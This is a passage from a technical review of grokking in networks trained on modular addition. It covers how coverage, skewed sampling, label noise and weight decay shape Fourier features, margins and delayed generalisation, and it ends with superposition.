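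Even then, the delay occurs only with certain amounts of training data. For p = 113, Nanda and colleagues saw grokking with 30% to 50% of the pairs, and it took longer with less data. In another of their set-ups, models trained on 5% or 10% of the pairs overfitted and never generalised, while models trained on 20% generalised without a delay.

Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, give a theoretical reason why coverage matters. They prove that a network in the kernel regime, where the weights barely move from their random starting values and the network can only recombine random features, needs a constant fraction of all pairs to learn modular addition because the task is so symmetric. On their account, grokking is the switch from this regime to one in which the network learns its own features. They could remove the delay between fitting the training data and generalising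 by changing the scale of the starting weights, but the network then took longer to generalise.

### How missing pairs disturb the gradient

Wang and colleagues put a bound on the error that gaps cause. Let ρ be the coverage and α the share of training labels that are wrong. While the weights are small, the difference between the real gradient and the one predicted from the full table has a variance of at most a constant times

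[(1 − ρ) + α] / (ρp³) × η²(c₁²ε² + c₂²ε⁴)

Here η is the learning rate, ε is a limit on the size of the weights, and c₁ and c₂ are the activation function's slope and curvature at zero. With correct labels, coverage enters only through (1 − ρ)/ρ:

| Coverage | (1 − ρ)/ρ | Bound on the typical error, relative to 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 |
| 30% | 2.33 | 3.1 |
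| 5% | 19 | 8.7 |

The input weight for 70 changes according to an average over the training pairs that contain 70. With fewer pairs, this average tends to differ more from the average over all pairs that contain 70. The part of the gradient that builds waves is proportional to 1/p, so for a neuron with aligned waves, the variance of this sampling error relative to the square of that part scales with (1 − ρ)/(ρp). The product ρp is the number of partners each symbol has in the training set, about 34 for p = 113 at 30% coverage and 17 for p = 23 at 75%. If this reasoning is right, a large modulus can tolerate much lower coverage than a small one.

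Missing pairs also bring back the slope term c₁, which vanishes for the full table. A few answers then never occur with 70, and the network can lower its training loss by exploiting this chance absence.

The errors average to zero over all possible training sets, but a run normally uses one training set, with the same gaps throughout. The errors can therefore keep pushing the weights in similar directions, which probably explains much of the noise that He and colleagues saw at the end of memorisation.

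### Adding more than two numbers

Summing more numbers is a simple way to enlarge the input space. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, trained a network to add four numbers modulo 47. They trained it on half of the task's roughly 4.9 million possible inputs, which is 382 times as many possible inputs as in the standard task with p = 113. Each neuron still ended up with a single frequency, and all 23 frequencies were about equally common.

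Li and colleagues' theory covers any number of summands, k. It describes the network that separates right from wrong answers by the widest margin for a given size of weights, when the activation function raises its input to the power k. Each neuron in that network has one frequency, and its output phase is the sum of its k input phases. The proof uses 2²ᵏ⁻²(p − 1) neurons, or 2,944 for four numbers modulo 47, though they say that fewer may be enough. The input space can therefore grow greatly without ending frequency competition, at least while coverage stays at 50% and sampling is even.

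Li and colleagues also found that grokking weakens as k rises from 2 to 5. They argue that a harder sum takes a transformer longer to fit, and that it generalises better by the time it has done so. But they lowered p as they raised k, to keep the datasets roughly equal in size:

| Numbers added | p | Possible inputs | Separate frequencies | Training examples per symbol in each position (approximate) |
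|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97 | 9,409 | 48 | 50 |
| 3 | 31 | 29,791 | 15 | 480 |
| 4 | 11 | 14,641 | 5 | 670 |
| 5 | 5 | 3,125 | 2 | 310 |

Coverage is 50% in every row, but each symbol appears in at least six times as many examples when there are more than two numbers to add. By the polling argument, that alone should reduce the noise from missing inputs. The experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of the sum's difficulty.

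With very low coverage, the delay can disappear. In *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization* (2024), Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues trained transformers to add between 16 and 128 numbers. For 16 numbers modulo 257, the network was trained on less than one in 10³⁰ of the possible inputs. It learned gradually without overfitting, and Saxena and colleagues attribute the absence of grokking to this tiny fraction. But they gave the networks each number as a point on a circle, which supplies a wave of frequency 1 from the start, so these results don't show whether frequencies would compete.

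### Common and rare pairs

Even a random sample of pairs has a kind of tail. In the network of He and colleagues, (3, 9) and (9, 3) are the same input, so a pair effectively appears twice if its mirror image is also in the training set.

The training set contains 75% of the 529 pairs, or about 397. On average, 95 of these (24%) have their mirror image in the held-out set, and those mirror images make up 72% of that set. This matches the held-out accuracy of roughly 70% at the end of memorisation.

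Before the network memorised the rare pairs, its accuracy on them fell to zero, below the 4% expected from guessing. This is probably because two sums that share a number have different answers unless they are mirror images, such as 3 + 9 and 9 + 3. Training on any other pair containing 3 or 9 therefore pushes the network towards a wrong answer for (3, 9). A rare pair counteracts this only half as strongly as a mirrored one.

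This tail is very shallow, since the common pairs are only twice as common as the rare ones. By comparison, under the idealised form of Zipf's law that Berman and Stapleton use, the most common word is a thousand times as common as the thousandth. The tail also depends on the architecture. In Wang and colleagues' network, x and y have separate weights, so (3, 9) and (9, 3) are different inputs and no pair counts double.

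### What uneven sampling does to the equations

Wang and colleagues' most general equation allows any sampling distribution, but their separation into frequencies assumes uniform sampling. The extension to non-uniform sampling in this section is a derivation, not a reported result.

Suppose training draws x and y independently, and each symbol y has probability r(y). Row y of every shift matrix is then multiplied by r(y). The reweighted matrices generally no longer commute, so they don't share the Fourier modes as eigenvectors. The part of the gradient that builds waves becomes

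rate of change of u(x) = c · p·r(x) · [sum over y of r(y)·v(y)·w(x + y)] + other terms

If v has frequency k and w has frequency l, their product contains a wave over y at the difference, k − l, and another at the sum, k + l. Under even sampling, both average to zero unless the two frequencies match. Under uneven sampling, what remains of each wave is proportional to the Fourier coefficient of r at that frequency:

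R(m) = size of the sum over y of r(y)·e^(2πi·my/p)

R(0) is always 1, which gives the usual term for matching frequencies. For even sampling, every other R(m) is 0.

If p = 5 and the symbols 0 to 4 have probabilities proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, the normalized probabilities are 0.438, 0.219, 0.146, 0.109 and 0.088. Multiplying the probability of each symbol y by cos(72°·y) and summing gives 0.326, and the same sum with sines is 0.146. R(1) is therefore √(0.326² + 0.146²), or about 0.36. The same calculation with 144° gives an R(2) of 0.27.

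Now let v be a wave of frequency 2 and w a wave of frequency 1, with magnitudes B and G. Under even sampling they would have no effect on u. Under this uneven sampling, their frequency difference of 1 produces a frequency-1 push on u that is 0.36 times the ½BG from two matching waves. Real-valued waves also interact through the sum of their frequencies, which is 3 here. On five symbols, frequency 3 is equivalent to frequency 2, so the sum adds a push of 0.27 times ½BG. Depending on the phases, the combined push is between 0.09 and 0.63 times ½BG.

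The effect also occurs at larger p. For p = 113 with the symbols in order of rank, adjacent frequencies couple at about 0.60. If the ranks are shuffled among the symbols, each frequency couples to all 55 others, with a typical strength of 0.22.

Each frequency's growth would then depend on the others, and a strong frequency could help a weak one grow. The factor p·r(x) mixes frequencies further. It is 2.19 for the most common symbol and 0.44 for the rarest, so it distorts any wave in u. Weight decay still shrinks all the weights at the same rate.

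Some of the "other terms" also matter. When x is 0, the answer is 0 in 44% of cases, so one input alone now gives information about the answer. A neuron with a non-zero slope at zero would respond to this first, because the slope terms are the largest while the weights are tiny. The slope terms also favour frequency 1 over frequency 2, by 0.36 to 0.27 before the factor p·r(x) is included, which would tend to break the tie between them.

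None of this changes the rule, so waves still give the right answer for every pair, however rare. A long training run with weight decay might therefore still end in single-frequency neurons. The derivation covers only the start of training, when the weights are small.

Numbers in real text are unevenly distributed too. *Convergent Evolution* counts how often each number occurs in a training corpus and finds peaks in the Fourier transform of those counts at periods of 2, 5 and 10. So for text, r itself has some large Fourier coefficients.

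### Experiments with skewed inputs

Few experiments have trained networks on modular arithmetic with skewed inputs. The main ones compare accuracy, which doesn't reveal whether frequencies couple.

The closest experiment is in *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (AlquBoj, AlQuabeh and colleagues, 2025), which trained a small network with learned embeddings on arithmetic modulo 97, using 30% of the pairs. It compared selecting those pairs at random, evenly across the symbols, and with a bias. The network usually generalised faster with even selection than with random selection, although the gap narrowed with large batches. With biased selection, it fitted its training data but consistently generalised worse.

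Their explanation is that weight decay shrinks a symbol's embedding at every step, while the gradient changes it only when the symbol appears in the batch. If the gradient g stays constant, the embedding e of a symbol with probability r follows

rate of change of e = −λe − r·g

and settles at −r·g/λ. A symbol that appears a tenth as often would end up with an embedding a tenth as long. In practice, a badly predicted symbol should have a larger gradient, which would offset some of this. The biased selection also left the network with few examples of some numbers, so low coverage of those numbers may account for part of the poor result.

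Saxena and colleagues found that skewing the training inputs can help. They counted an answer as correct if its error was at most 0.5% of the modulus. When they drew all the training numbers uniformly, accuracy was 1.2% to 1.3%, about the level of guessing. When they made zeros much more common in training, accuracy on uniformly drawn test inputs rose to 99.8% for 16 numbers modulo 257 and 96.1% for 128 numbers. Over-representing another fixed number worked about as well.

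The two results conflict less than they seem to. Extra zeros turn some examples into shorter sums, which the network learned first. The remaining entries still cover all the symbols evenly, so no symbol becomes rare enough to lose its embedding.

Kikuchi, Masuya and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* that the benefit doesn't require skewed inputs. They sample the inputs uniformly but sometimes ask for the sum modulo a multiple of the original modulus. For example, 4 + 3 + 4 is 1 modulo 5 but 11 modulo 20, so the sum doesn't wrap around under the larger modulus. When adding 64 numbers modulo 974,269 with 100,000 training examples, 97.0% of this method's answers had an error within 5% of the modulus, compared with 9.5% for the method with extra zeros.

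Kikuchi and colleagues also prove that extra zeros can leave a gap between training and test loss. If the training loss is at most δ and the average loss on inputs without zeros is at least ε, the gap for N numbers is at least ε(1 − 1/q)ᴺ − δ. The bound guarantees a gap only while the network still fails on inputs without zeros, because ε is close to zero once it has learned the general rule.

Outside arithmetic, uneven sampling can produce grokking by itself. In *Grokking Explained*, Carvalho, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of four classes, each with two subclasses, and made some subclasses rare in training. The network then generalised late, even when data was plentiful. When they removed a subclass, the network didn't grok.

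They conclude that grokking comes from a mismatch between training and test data, and that small training sets matter because they create this mismatch. This explanation fits their own dataset better than the standard toy task, where a random split draws training and test pairs from the same distribution. Still, the experiment shows that a few examples of a rare category can be enough for late generalisation.

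### The long tail in language

In modular addition, every symbol depends on the same rule about equally often, which helps explain why held-out accuracy can jump all at once. Regularities in language have a long tail. According to *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026), a token becomes easy to predict only after the model has learned the regularities behind it, so these learning times also have a long tail. Late clean-up in a language model would then probably consist of many small events spread over training, with rare patterns still being memorised long after clean-up had finished for common ones.

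According to the review of earlier work in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the language models OLMo and GPT-J represent a factual relation in a simple linear form only if its subject and object occur together often enough in the training text. The review also cites evidence that weight decay shrinks rare tokens the most, an effect that isn't visible in the overall training loss.

The same review describes a case closer to modular addition. Induction heads are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed it last time. The rule for copying is the same for every token, as the rule for addition is for every pair, but induction heads copy rare tokens less reliably.

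## Noise-free labels, weight decay and long training

The labels in modular addition always follow the rule, so a network can fit every example and then train for thousands more passes with almost nothing left to learn from them. During that time, even a weak pressure such as weight decay can reshape the weights.

### After every answer is right

For each training example, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss pushes up the labelled answer's score with strength 1 − q, where q is the probability the network already gives that answer. If p = 97 and the right answer's score exceeds each of the 96 wrong ones by the same gap g, then q = eᵍ/(eᵍ + 96). As g grows, q quickly approaches 1 and the push shrinks toward zero.

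Now suppose that 10% of the labels are wrong, with a new wrong answer drawn at random each time. The network can't predict these errors, so its average loss is lowest when it gives the right answer a probability of 90% and splits the other 10% equally among the 96 wrong ones. The right answer is then 0.9 ÷ (0.1/96) = 864 times as likely as any particular wrong one, so the best gap between their scores is ln 864, or about 6.8. The average push on the right answer's score is now 0.9 − q.

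| Gap g | Push with clean labels | Average push with 10% fresh noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| 6.8 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.004 | −0.096 |
| 20 | 0.0000002 | −0.1 |

With clean labels, the push is about 500,000 times weaker at a gap of 20 than at 6.8, but it never changes direction. A gap of 20 is realistic because it corresponds to the test loss of about 0.0000002 that Nanda and colleagues' transformer reached.

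With fresh noise, the examples push the gap up when it is below 6.8 and down when it is above, so they counteract weight decay if it makes the gap too small. The loss can't fall below 0.78, however long training lasts. Even at a gap of 6.8, a correctly labelled example pushes the correct answer's score up with strength 0.1 and a wrongly labelled one pushes it down with strength 0.9, so the two cancel only on average. Weight decay can still shrink parts of the network that don't affect its answers.

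Clean labels also mean that, late in training, nearly all of the remaining gradient comes from the pairs with the smallest gaps. A pair with a gap of 10 contributes about 22,000 times as much gradient as a pair with a gap of 20. Training therefore keeps widening the smallest gaps, even though the network already answers those pairs correctly.

### From memorising to a wide margin

An implicit bias is the tendency of a training procedure to find some solutions that fit the data more often than others. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, explain grokking as a switch from one implicit bias to another.

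Their theory covers networks that start with large weights and train with weak weight decay. Let α be the factor that multiplies the starting weights and λ the decay strength. While the weights are large, tiny changes in their direction can fit the training data, so the network stays in the kernel regime of random features, which for modular addition means memorising. Weight decay shrinks the factor from α to αe^(−λt) after time t. Once it is down to about 1, tiny changes in direction no longer produce large enough scores, and the network has to develop new features.

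The switch therefore comes at about t = (ln α)/λ. With α = 100 and λ = 0.001, that is about 4,600 units of training time. Raising α to 10,000 only doubles this time, and halving λ also doubles it. Lyu and colleagues prove that the switch is sharp. For any small fraction c, if α is large enough, the network is still in the kernel regime at t = (1 − c)(ln α)/λ and has left it by t = (1 + c)(ln α)/λ.

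After the switch, the weights move towards a solution with a wide margin for their size. The proof guarantees only that they nearly meet the first-order conditions for the widest margin, so they could reach a solution that is only locally optimal. It also requires a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU. A ReLU network with 1,024 neurons nevertheless behaved much as the theory predicts. On addition modulo 97, it fitted its training pairs within a million steps and generalised after roughly ten million.

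Weight decay is most of the reason the network generalises quickly. When Lyu and colleagues removed it, the margin kept growing and the network eventually generalised, but test accuracy rose gradually between 10¹⁰⁰ and 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ units of training time. They could simulate training this long only by increasing the learning rate as the loss fell. Other features of training can evidently speed up generalisation too, because Gromov's network grokked without weight decay in an ordinary run.

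The late bias doesn't require an ever-growing gap. Lyu and colleagues also trained a model to fill in a 97 × 97 multiplication table from 5% of its entries, using squared error, which gives every entry a finite target. The model fitted the known entries in about ten steps while filling the others with values near zero, and it learned the rest of the table after about a million steps. The late bias depends on the model being able to fit its targets exactly, because weight decay can then move it toward a smaller solution.

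The late bias also does not always improve generalisation. In a simple linear classifier, the early bias favours solutions that spread weight over many inputs, and the late bias favours solutions that use only a few inputs. When only 3 of 100,000 inputs affected the label, the classifier grokked. When the label depended on a mixture of many inputs, test accuracy reached 100% early and later fell to nearly 50%, which is chance. Lyu and colleagues call this "misgrokking". Long training helps with modular addition partly because the rule happens to suit the late bias.

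### Why the widest margin consists of waves

A network's margin is the smallest gap, over all input pairs, between the right answer's score and the highest wrong answer's score. Doubling every weight of a two-layer squaring network multiplies its scores by eight without changing its answers, so margins are comparable only between networks with the same weight norm. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) worked out which two-layer squaring networks of a given norm have the largest margin on the full addition table.

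They prove that when the task is to add two numbers, every neuron in such a network has a single frequency and aligned phases, a result Li and colleagues later extended to longer sums. They also prove that every frequency appears in at least one neuron. The theorem applies to networks with at least 4(p − 1) neurons, which is 448 for p = 113.

The proof starts with an average that is easier to calculate than the margin. For one neuron, this is the right answer's score minus the mean score of the wrong answers, averaged over all pairs. It is proportional to the sum of A·B·G·cos D over all frequencies, which is the energy that training also increases at the very start, according to the follow-up by He and colleagues. As in the follow-up, a single, perfectly aligned frequency gives the largest value.

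Morwani and colleagues then combine such neurons so that all pairs have the same margin and all wrong answers get the same score. The average margin then equals the minimum, so no other network can do better. This step requires the table to be symmetric and complete and the labels to be correct.

A network can get every answer right without using waves in this way. Morwani and colleagues construct one that fits every pair without concentrating each neuron on a single frequency, but its margin is smaller. When they trained networks with squared activations on addition modulo 71, almost all of each neuron's squared magnitude was at one frequency. With ReLU and ordinary weight decay, the share was about 90%.

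The theorem describes the best possible solution but doesn't prove that training reaches it. It also assumes a penalty on large weights that differs slightly from ordinary weight decay. Nanda and colleagues' transformer kept only five frequencies, so it did not reach a solution of this form, but its architecture also differs from the one in the theorem.

The same energy also matters at the start of training, so single frequencies and aligned phases have an advantage both early and late. The late advantage requires labels the network can fit, since otherwise no positive margin exists, but the early one requires only that the right answers outweigh the errors on average.

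### Fresh noise and fixed errors

Most experiments with label noise corrupt the labels once, before training, so the network trains on the same wrong labels on every pass. A network with enough capacity can memorise these errors, bring its training loss close to zero and keep widening its margin. The late phase still occurs, but the memorised errors now help keep the training loss low, so weight decay can't remove them without raising that loss.

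Text is closer to fresh noise because similar contexts continue in different ways. But each passage has a fixed continuation, so a passage repeated many times in training becomes more like a fixed error, which the model can memorise.

Fresh noise doesn't necessarily prevent late generalisation. Lyu and colleagues restate a theorem about a simple network trained to predict a number, with new random noise added to the target at every step. The network first finds a solution that fits the underlying data but generalises poorly. The noise then plays the role of weight decay, slowly moving the network towards other solutions that also fit but where small changes in the weights affect the loss less, and these generalise. This takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η², where η is the learning rate, so halving the rate quadruples the number of steps. The theorem covers squared error and a rule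 that depends on few inputs, so it doesn't establish how fresh noise would affect frequencies in modular addition.

### Training with fixed wrong labels

*To grok or not to grok* (Doshi, Das, He and Gromov, 2023), an early study of arithmetic with corrupted labels, found that a network can memorise wrong labels and learn the general rule at the same time. It also found that the Fourier transform of a neuron's weights helps to show whether the neuron contributes to memorisation or to the general rule.

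In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop measured how this balance changes as the share of wrong training labels increases. The networks had 256 ReLU neurons and trained on 30% of the pairs for p = 97, with up to 30% of the training labels wrong. As that share increased, accuracy on held-out pairs fell from above 99.9% to 0.4%, below the 1% expected from guessing.

Swaroop then rebuilt each network using only the dominant frequency and three phases of each neuron's weights. He replaced the input weights with square waves, which resemble what these ReLU networks learn, and the output weights with cosines. All the waves had the same height. He did this for the finished networks and for copies saved when each network first got 99% of its training labels right.

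| Wrong labels | Finished network | Rebuilt from the finished network | Rebuilt from the early copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.98% | 99.9% | 85.2% |
| 10% | 55.2% | 99.5% | 84.0% |
| 20% | 5.2% | 98.5% | 78.0% |
| 30% | 0.4% | 95.8% | 67.6% |

The early copies themselves scored close to zero on held-out pairs, so much of the information needed for the general solution was present before the networks could use it. Applying the same procedure to random weights gave about 1% accuracy, so the procedure doesn't create the solution by itself, though it does contribute by making every neuron a perfect wave of equal strength. This is good evidence that the weights contain the right frequencies and phases, but it doesn't show that a network with 0.4% accuracy was about to generalise.

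The number of neurons with a clear periodic pattern fell as the noise increased. In those that remained, all three lists of weights had the same dominant frequency, and the output phase matched the sum of the input phases with a circular correlation of at least 0.996 at every noise level, where 1 is perfect. Swaroop selected these neurons by how periodic their input weights were, which did not guarantee that their phases would align.

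Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, went further and corrupted up to 80% of the training labels. They trained two-layer networks for p = 113 on half of the pairs. After training, they found the strongest frequency in each neuron's output weights, kept the parts of its weights at that frequency, and deleted the rest. Even with 80% noise, the filtered networks had near-perfect test accuracy. The deleted parts fitted many of the wrong labels but contributed little to generalisation.

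This is stronger evidence than rebuilding, because the filter only removes components and leaves the surviving waves at their learned heights. But it still relies on knowing that the solution consists of waves. When Liu and Lu removed whole neurons instead, accuracy improved much less, which suggests that the general rule and the memorised errors share neurons.

A network can find the rule when four out of five labels are wrong because the errors are spread evenly over 112 wrong answers and only the right answers follow a common pattern. Each wrong answer has a probability of only 0.7%, so the right answer, at 20%, is 28 times as likely as any particular wrong one. In the theory of Wang and colleagues, an error rate of 80% reduces the part of the gradient that builds waves to a fifth of its strength, without favouring any frequency. Systematic errors, such as people often confusing two categories,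 could be much more harmful.

The memorised errors also seem to rely on the asymmetric part of ReLU. The general solution needs only the symmetric part, |s|/2. When Liu and Lu replaced ReLU with squaring after training, test accuracy stayed the same or improved, but the network reproduced fewer of the wrong labels. They conclude that ReLU networks store the rule symmetrically and the errors asymmetrically.

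### When weight decay removes the errors

Label noise doesn't always stop a network from generalising. Wang and colleagues trained networks with 2,000 neurons for p = 113 on 80% of the pairs, gave 10% of those pairs random labels, and varied only the weight decay.

| Weight decay | Correctly labelled training pairs | Wrongly labelled training pairs | Held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Memorised | Memorised | Accuracy of 0% |
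| 0.0001 | Learned | Memorised | Accuracy of almost 100% |
| 0.0005 | Learned | Forgotten | Good accuracy |
| 0.001 | Not learned | Not learned | Not learned |

In the second row, the network generalised almost perfectly but kept its memorised errors, so good test accuracy doesn't prove that the clean-up is complete. In the third row, weight decay removed the errors too, because memorising each one lowered the loss for only one pair and needed its own adjustments to the weights. Doubling the weight decay again made training fail altogether.

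With 10% noise, this network did far better than Swaroop's, which reached 55%. It also had about eight times as many neurons and much higher coverage, so the difference doesn't come from weight decay alone.

Wang and colleagues also found that the growth of the neurons with the clearest frequencies came almost entirely from correctly labelled pairs. This fits the idea that the labelling errors mostly cancel in the gradient that builds waves.

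Early in training, however, networks fit the wrong labels slightly faster than the right ones. Liu and Lu found this with several training methods, and Wang and colleagues trace the difference to the structure of the addition table. Correctly labelled pairs with the same number in the same position always have different answers, so learning one doesn't help with the other, whereas random labels sometimes coincide. On the full table with 10% noise, a wrongly labelled pair shares its label and one of its numbers with about two other pairs on average, compared with 0.2 for a correctly labelled pair.

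Networks trained on natural data usually fit correct labels before wrong ones, because similar inputs tend to have the same label. Yet Liu and Lu also saw an early lead for wrong labels in a network that classified handwritten digits and processed all its training data at every step. The structure of the addition table can't explain that case, so something about this way of training probably contributes too.

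### The same features without the delay

Grokking might produce a different solution from ordinary training because it lasts so long. Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Grokking vs. Learning* by training networks with the same data, architecture and weight decay but different scales of starting weights. For p = 113 and 70% of the pairs, larger starting weights led to grokking, while smaller ones led to steady learning, in which test accuracy rose without a long delay.

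Both groups learned Fourier features. The mean inverse participation ratio was 0.43 after grokking and 0.53 after steady learning. A neuron with one pure frequency scores about 0.5 on this version of the measure, so single-frequency neurons can form without a long delay.

The networks did differ in how many weights they needed. Manning-Coe and colleagues deleted the smallest weights and measured how quickly accuracy fell. Some of the steadily trained networks withstood much more deletion than the grokked ones, but this advantage disappeared when the batch size rose from 64 to 200. With stronger weight decay, a steadily trained network could lose 95% of its weights with a 5% drop in accuracy. But its mean inverse participation ratio had fallen almost tenfold, which means its clean waves were breaking down, so more clean-up doesn't always produce clearer frequencies.

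They repeated the comparison on a physics task, in which a network classifies pictures of a simple model of a magnet as ordered or disordered. The grokked and steadily trained networks again learned the same feature, the energy of the magnet. But this feature did not become clearer during the delay before generalisation, when the weights changed mostly by shrinking towards zero. Grokking therefore does not always involve the hidden progress that Nanda and colleagues saw in modular addition.

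Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, removed the delay by changing a transformer's architecture. The modified transformer trained on 30% of the pairs for p = 113, like the standard one, but its internal vectors had a fixed length of 1 and its scores were limited to between −10 and 10. Training and test accuracy rose together from the start, and the network still used Fourier features, so these features evidently don't require scores that can grow without limit.

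Under the same constraint, the network fitted its training data on rearrangements of five objects but did not generalise in any run. Yildirim attributes the difference to geometry, arguing that fixed-length vectors suit waves but not the structures networks learn for rearrangements.

Even with clean labels and an ordinary architecture, the delay isn't guaranteed. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports that the range of model sizes that consistently grok narrows as p grows. For p = 193, 197 and 199, none of the sizes tested showed a delay in all ten runs.

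### Delayed generalisation in language models

A language model rarely fits every training example. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) studies neural collapse, a related effect late in training in which a classifier's representations of each class shrink towards a single point. The standard conditions for neural collapse are training towards zero loss, noise-free labels, classes of equal size, and no more classes than the representation has dimensions. Language modelling violates all of them, because models see most text only once or a few times, continuations are uncertain, token frequencies are uneven, and the vocabulary usually has more tokens than the representation has dimensions.

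The noise-free condition nearly holds for the tokens that Scheibner and colleagues found almost perfectly predictable in long contexts. The best gap for these tokens is very large, so the model can keep increasing its confidence in them, while its confidence in other tokens soon reaches a limit. A language model could therefore be in something like a late phase for some predictions while still learning others.

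Grokking also needs a different definition when a model sees each passage about once. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) notes that a language model's training loss can level off before the model has seen the later data, so a low loss on that data can't come from memorising it through repetition. Tests of the model's abilities also use tasks other than the one it trained on.

Researchers can still look for abilities that appear late. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) tests for delayed generalisation with BLiMP, a collection of paired sentences that differ slightly, one grammatical and one not, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". The paper also cites work arguing that models learn to copy in a way that resembles grokking, as their induction heads develop.

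A model may improve late on such a test simply because it needs a lot of text to learn a rare rule, rather than because of clean-up. Evidence for clean-up would have to show that the rule was already in the weights and that something else was masking it, as the filtered networks of Liu and Lu do for modular addition. This is much harder to show for grammar because nobody has a complete list of grammatical features to filter by.

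Training on fresh data also leaves less memorized detail to remove later. A model that sees a passage only once isn't repeatedly trained to reproduce it, so weight decay and later updates can erode the passage's details throughout training. This is consistent with the lack of delayed generalization when models learn five-digit addition from fresh examples.

### How much each finding depends on clean labels

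Clean-up, the removal of memorised answers, depends most on noise-free labels. Removing a memorised answer doesn't raise the training loss if a general rule gives the same answer, but removing a memorised error does. Weight decay can still remove memorised errors, as it did in one of Wang and colleagues' four runs, but only within a limited range of strengths. Clean-up can be incomplete even with noise-free labels. When Liu and Lu filtered networks trained without noise, test accuracy still improved.

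Frequency competition within neurons is less sensitive to label errors. With more errors, fewer neurons develop one clearly dominant frequency, and the weaker frequencies remain because they help store the wrong labels. But the dominant frequencies can still encode the whole rule when most labels are wrong.

Phase alignment depends least on clean labels. It holds in Swaroop's structured neurons at every noise level, and it appears before the wave strengths settle. Swaroop rebuilt the early copies with the networks' learned heights and biases, instead of equal heights and no biases, and accuracy was only 37% to 63%. The activation function affects phase alignment more than noise does. With tanh and clean labels, many output phases were half a turn away from the sum of the input phases.

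## Single-skill networks with capacity to spare

The p = 23 network of He and colleagues uses 512 neurons to represent 11 frequencies, or about 46 neurons per frequency, so no two frequencies have to share a neuron.

The task needs far fewer neurons. With squaring as the activation, three neurons per frequency are enough if their input phases are 0°, 60° and 120°. Doubling those phases gives 0°, 120° and 240°, and multiplying them by four gives 0°, 240° and 120°. Both sets are evenly spaced, so the two unwanted cosines in the squaring calculation cancel exactly. Eleven frequencies therefore need 33 neurons, and the network has more than 15 times as many.

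This spare capacity may explain the single-frequency neurons, though a network with room for specialised neurons could still learn ones that mix frequencies.

### What happens when dimensions run short

A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. One cause of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

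Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced superposition in a small network that compresses a list of features into fewer numbers and then tries to restore the list. A ReLU at the end filters out some of the errors. When they compressed five features into two dimensions, the result depended on sparsity, which is how often a feature is zero:

| Sparsity | Arrangement in two dimensions | Capacity of each feature |
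|---|---|---|
| Features are rarely zero | The two most important features are at right angles, and the network drops the other three. | 1 for two features, 0 for three |
| 80% | Four features form two pairs that point in opposite directions, and the network drops the fifth. | 1/2 for four features, 0 for one |
| 90% | All five features form a pentagon. | 2/5 for all five |

A feature's capacity is the fraction of a dimension that it takes up. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define it as

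Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where wᵢ is the direction that represents feature i, and the sum includes i itself. A direction at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. In a regular pentagon, the squared overlaps of one direction with all five are 1, 0.10, 0.10, 0.65 and 0.65. They add up to 2.5, so the capacity is 1/2.5, or 0.4. The total capacity can't exceed the number of dimensions, and in the table it is 2 in every row.

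Sparse features can share a dimension with little error because they rarely interfere with each other. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an example with two features in one dimension, where one raises the value by 1 and the other lowers it by 1. A ReLU can recover both correctly unless they are active together. If each is active 10% of the time, independently of the other, they coincide 1% of the time and the expected squared error is 0.02. Storing only one feature and always outputting zero for the other gives an error of 0.10.

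Importance matters as well. Scherlis and colleagues worked out the best allocation for a network that has to compute a weighted sum of squared features with fewer neurons than features. A feature's importance v is its weight in that sum. The other quantity they need is kurtosis, k, which is the average fourth power of a feature divided by the square of its average square. It is high for features that are usually zero and occasionally large. If k is above 3, the best allocation is as follows:

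- A feature with v above a threshold λ gets a whole dimension.
- A feature with v between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ shares dimensions with others.
- A feature with v below 2λ/(k − 1) gets nothing.

The value of λ depends on how many dimensions are available. For a feature that is +1 or −1 10% of the time and otherwise zero, k is 10, so features share dimensions if their importance is between 0.22λ and λ. If the feature is active only 1% of the time, k is 100 and the range starts at 0.02λ. If k is 3 or less, no features share dimensions, and the most important features get one each until the dimensions run out.

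### Waves have little reason to share

Kurtosis can also be calculated for the waves in modular addition, although Scherlis and colleagues did not do this. Over evenly sampled numbers, a cosine wave has an average square of 1/2 and an average fourth power of 3/8, so its kurtosis is (3/8)/(1/2)² = 1.5, well below 3. Waves are dense features because their values are seldom close to zero.

By this reasoning, a network with too few dimensions would drop whole frequencies before representing several in the same dimensions. Consistent with this, Ding and colleagues found that fewer frequencies survived when they made the embedding smaller.

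Adding skills could change this. Suppose a network has s equally common skills, and each wave is active only when its own skill is in use. The wave is then zero in all but 1/s of the examples, and its kurtosis rises to 1.5s, which reaches the threshold of 3 with two skills and exceeds it with three. The threshold is only a rough guide, because it comes from a different task with independent features, but adding skills probably does favor sharing. A single skill keeps all the useful features active all the time, which removes the main reason for sharing, whereas a language model has many skills that it uses rarely.

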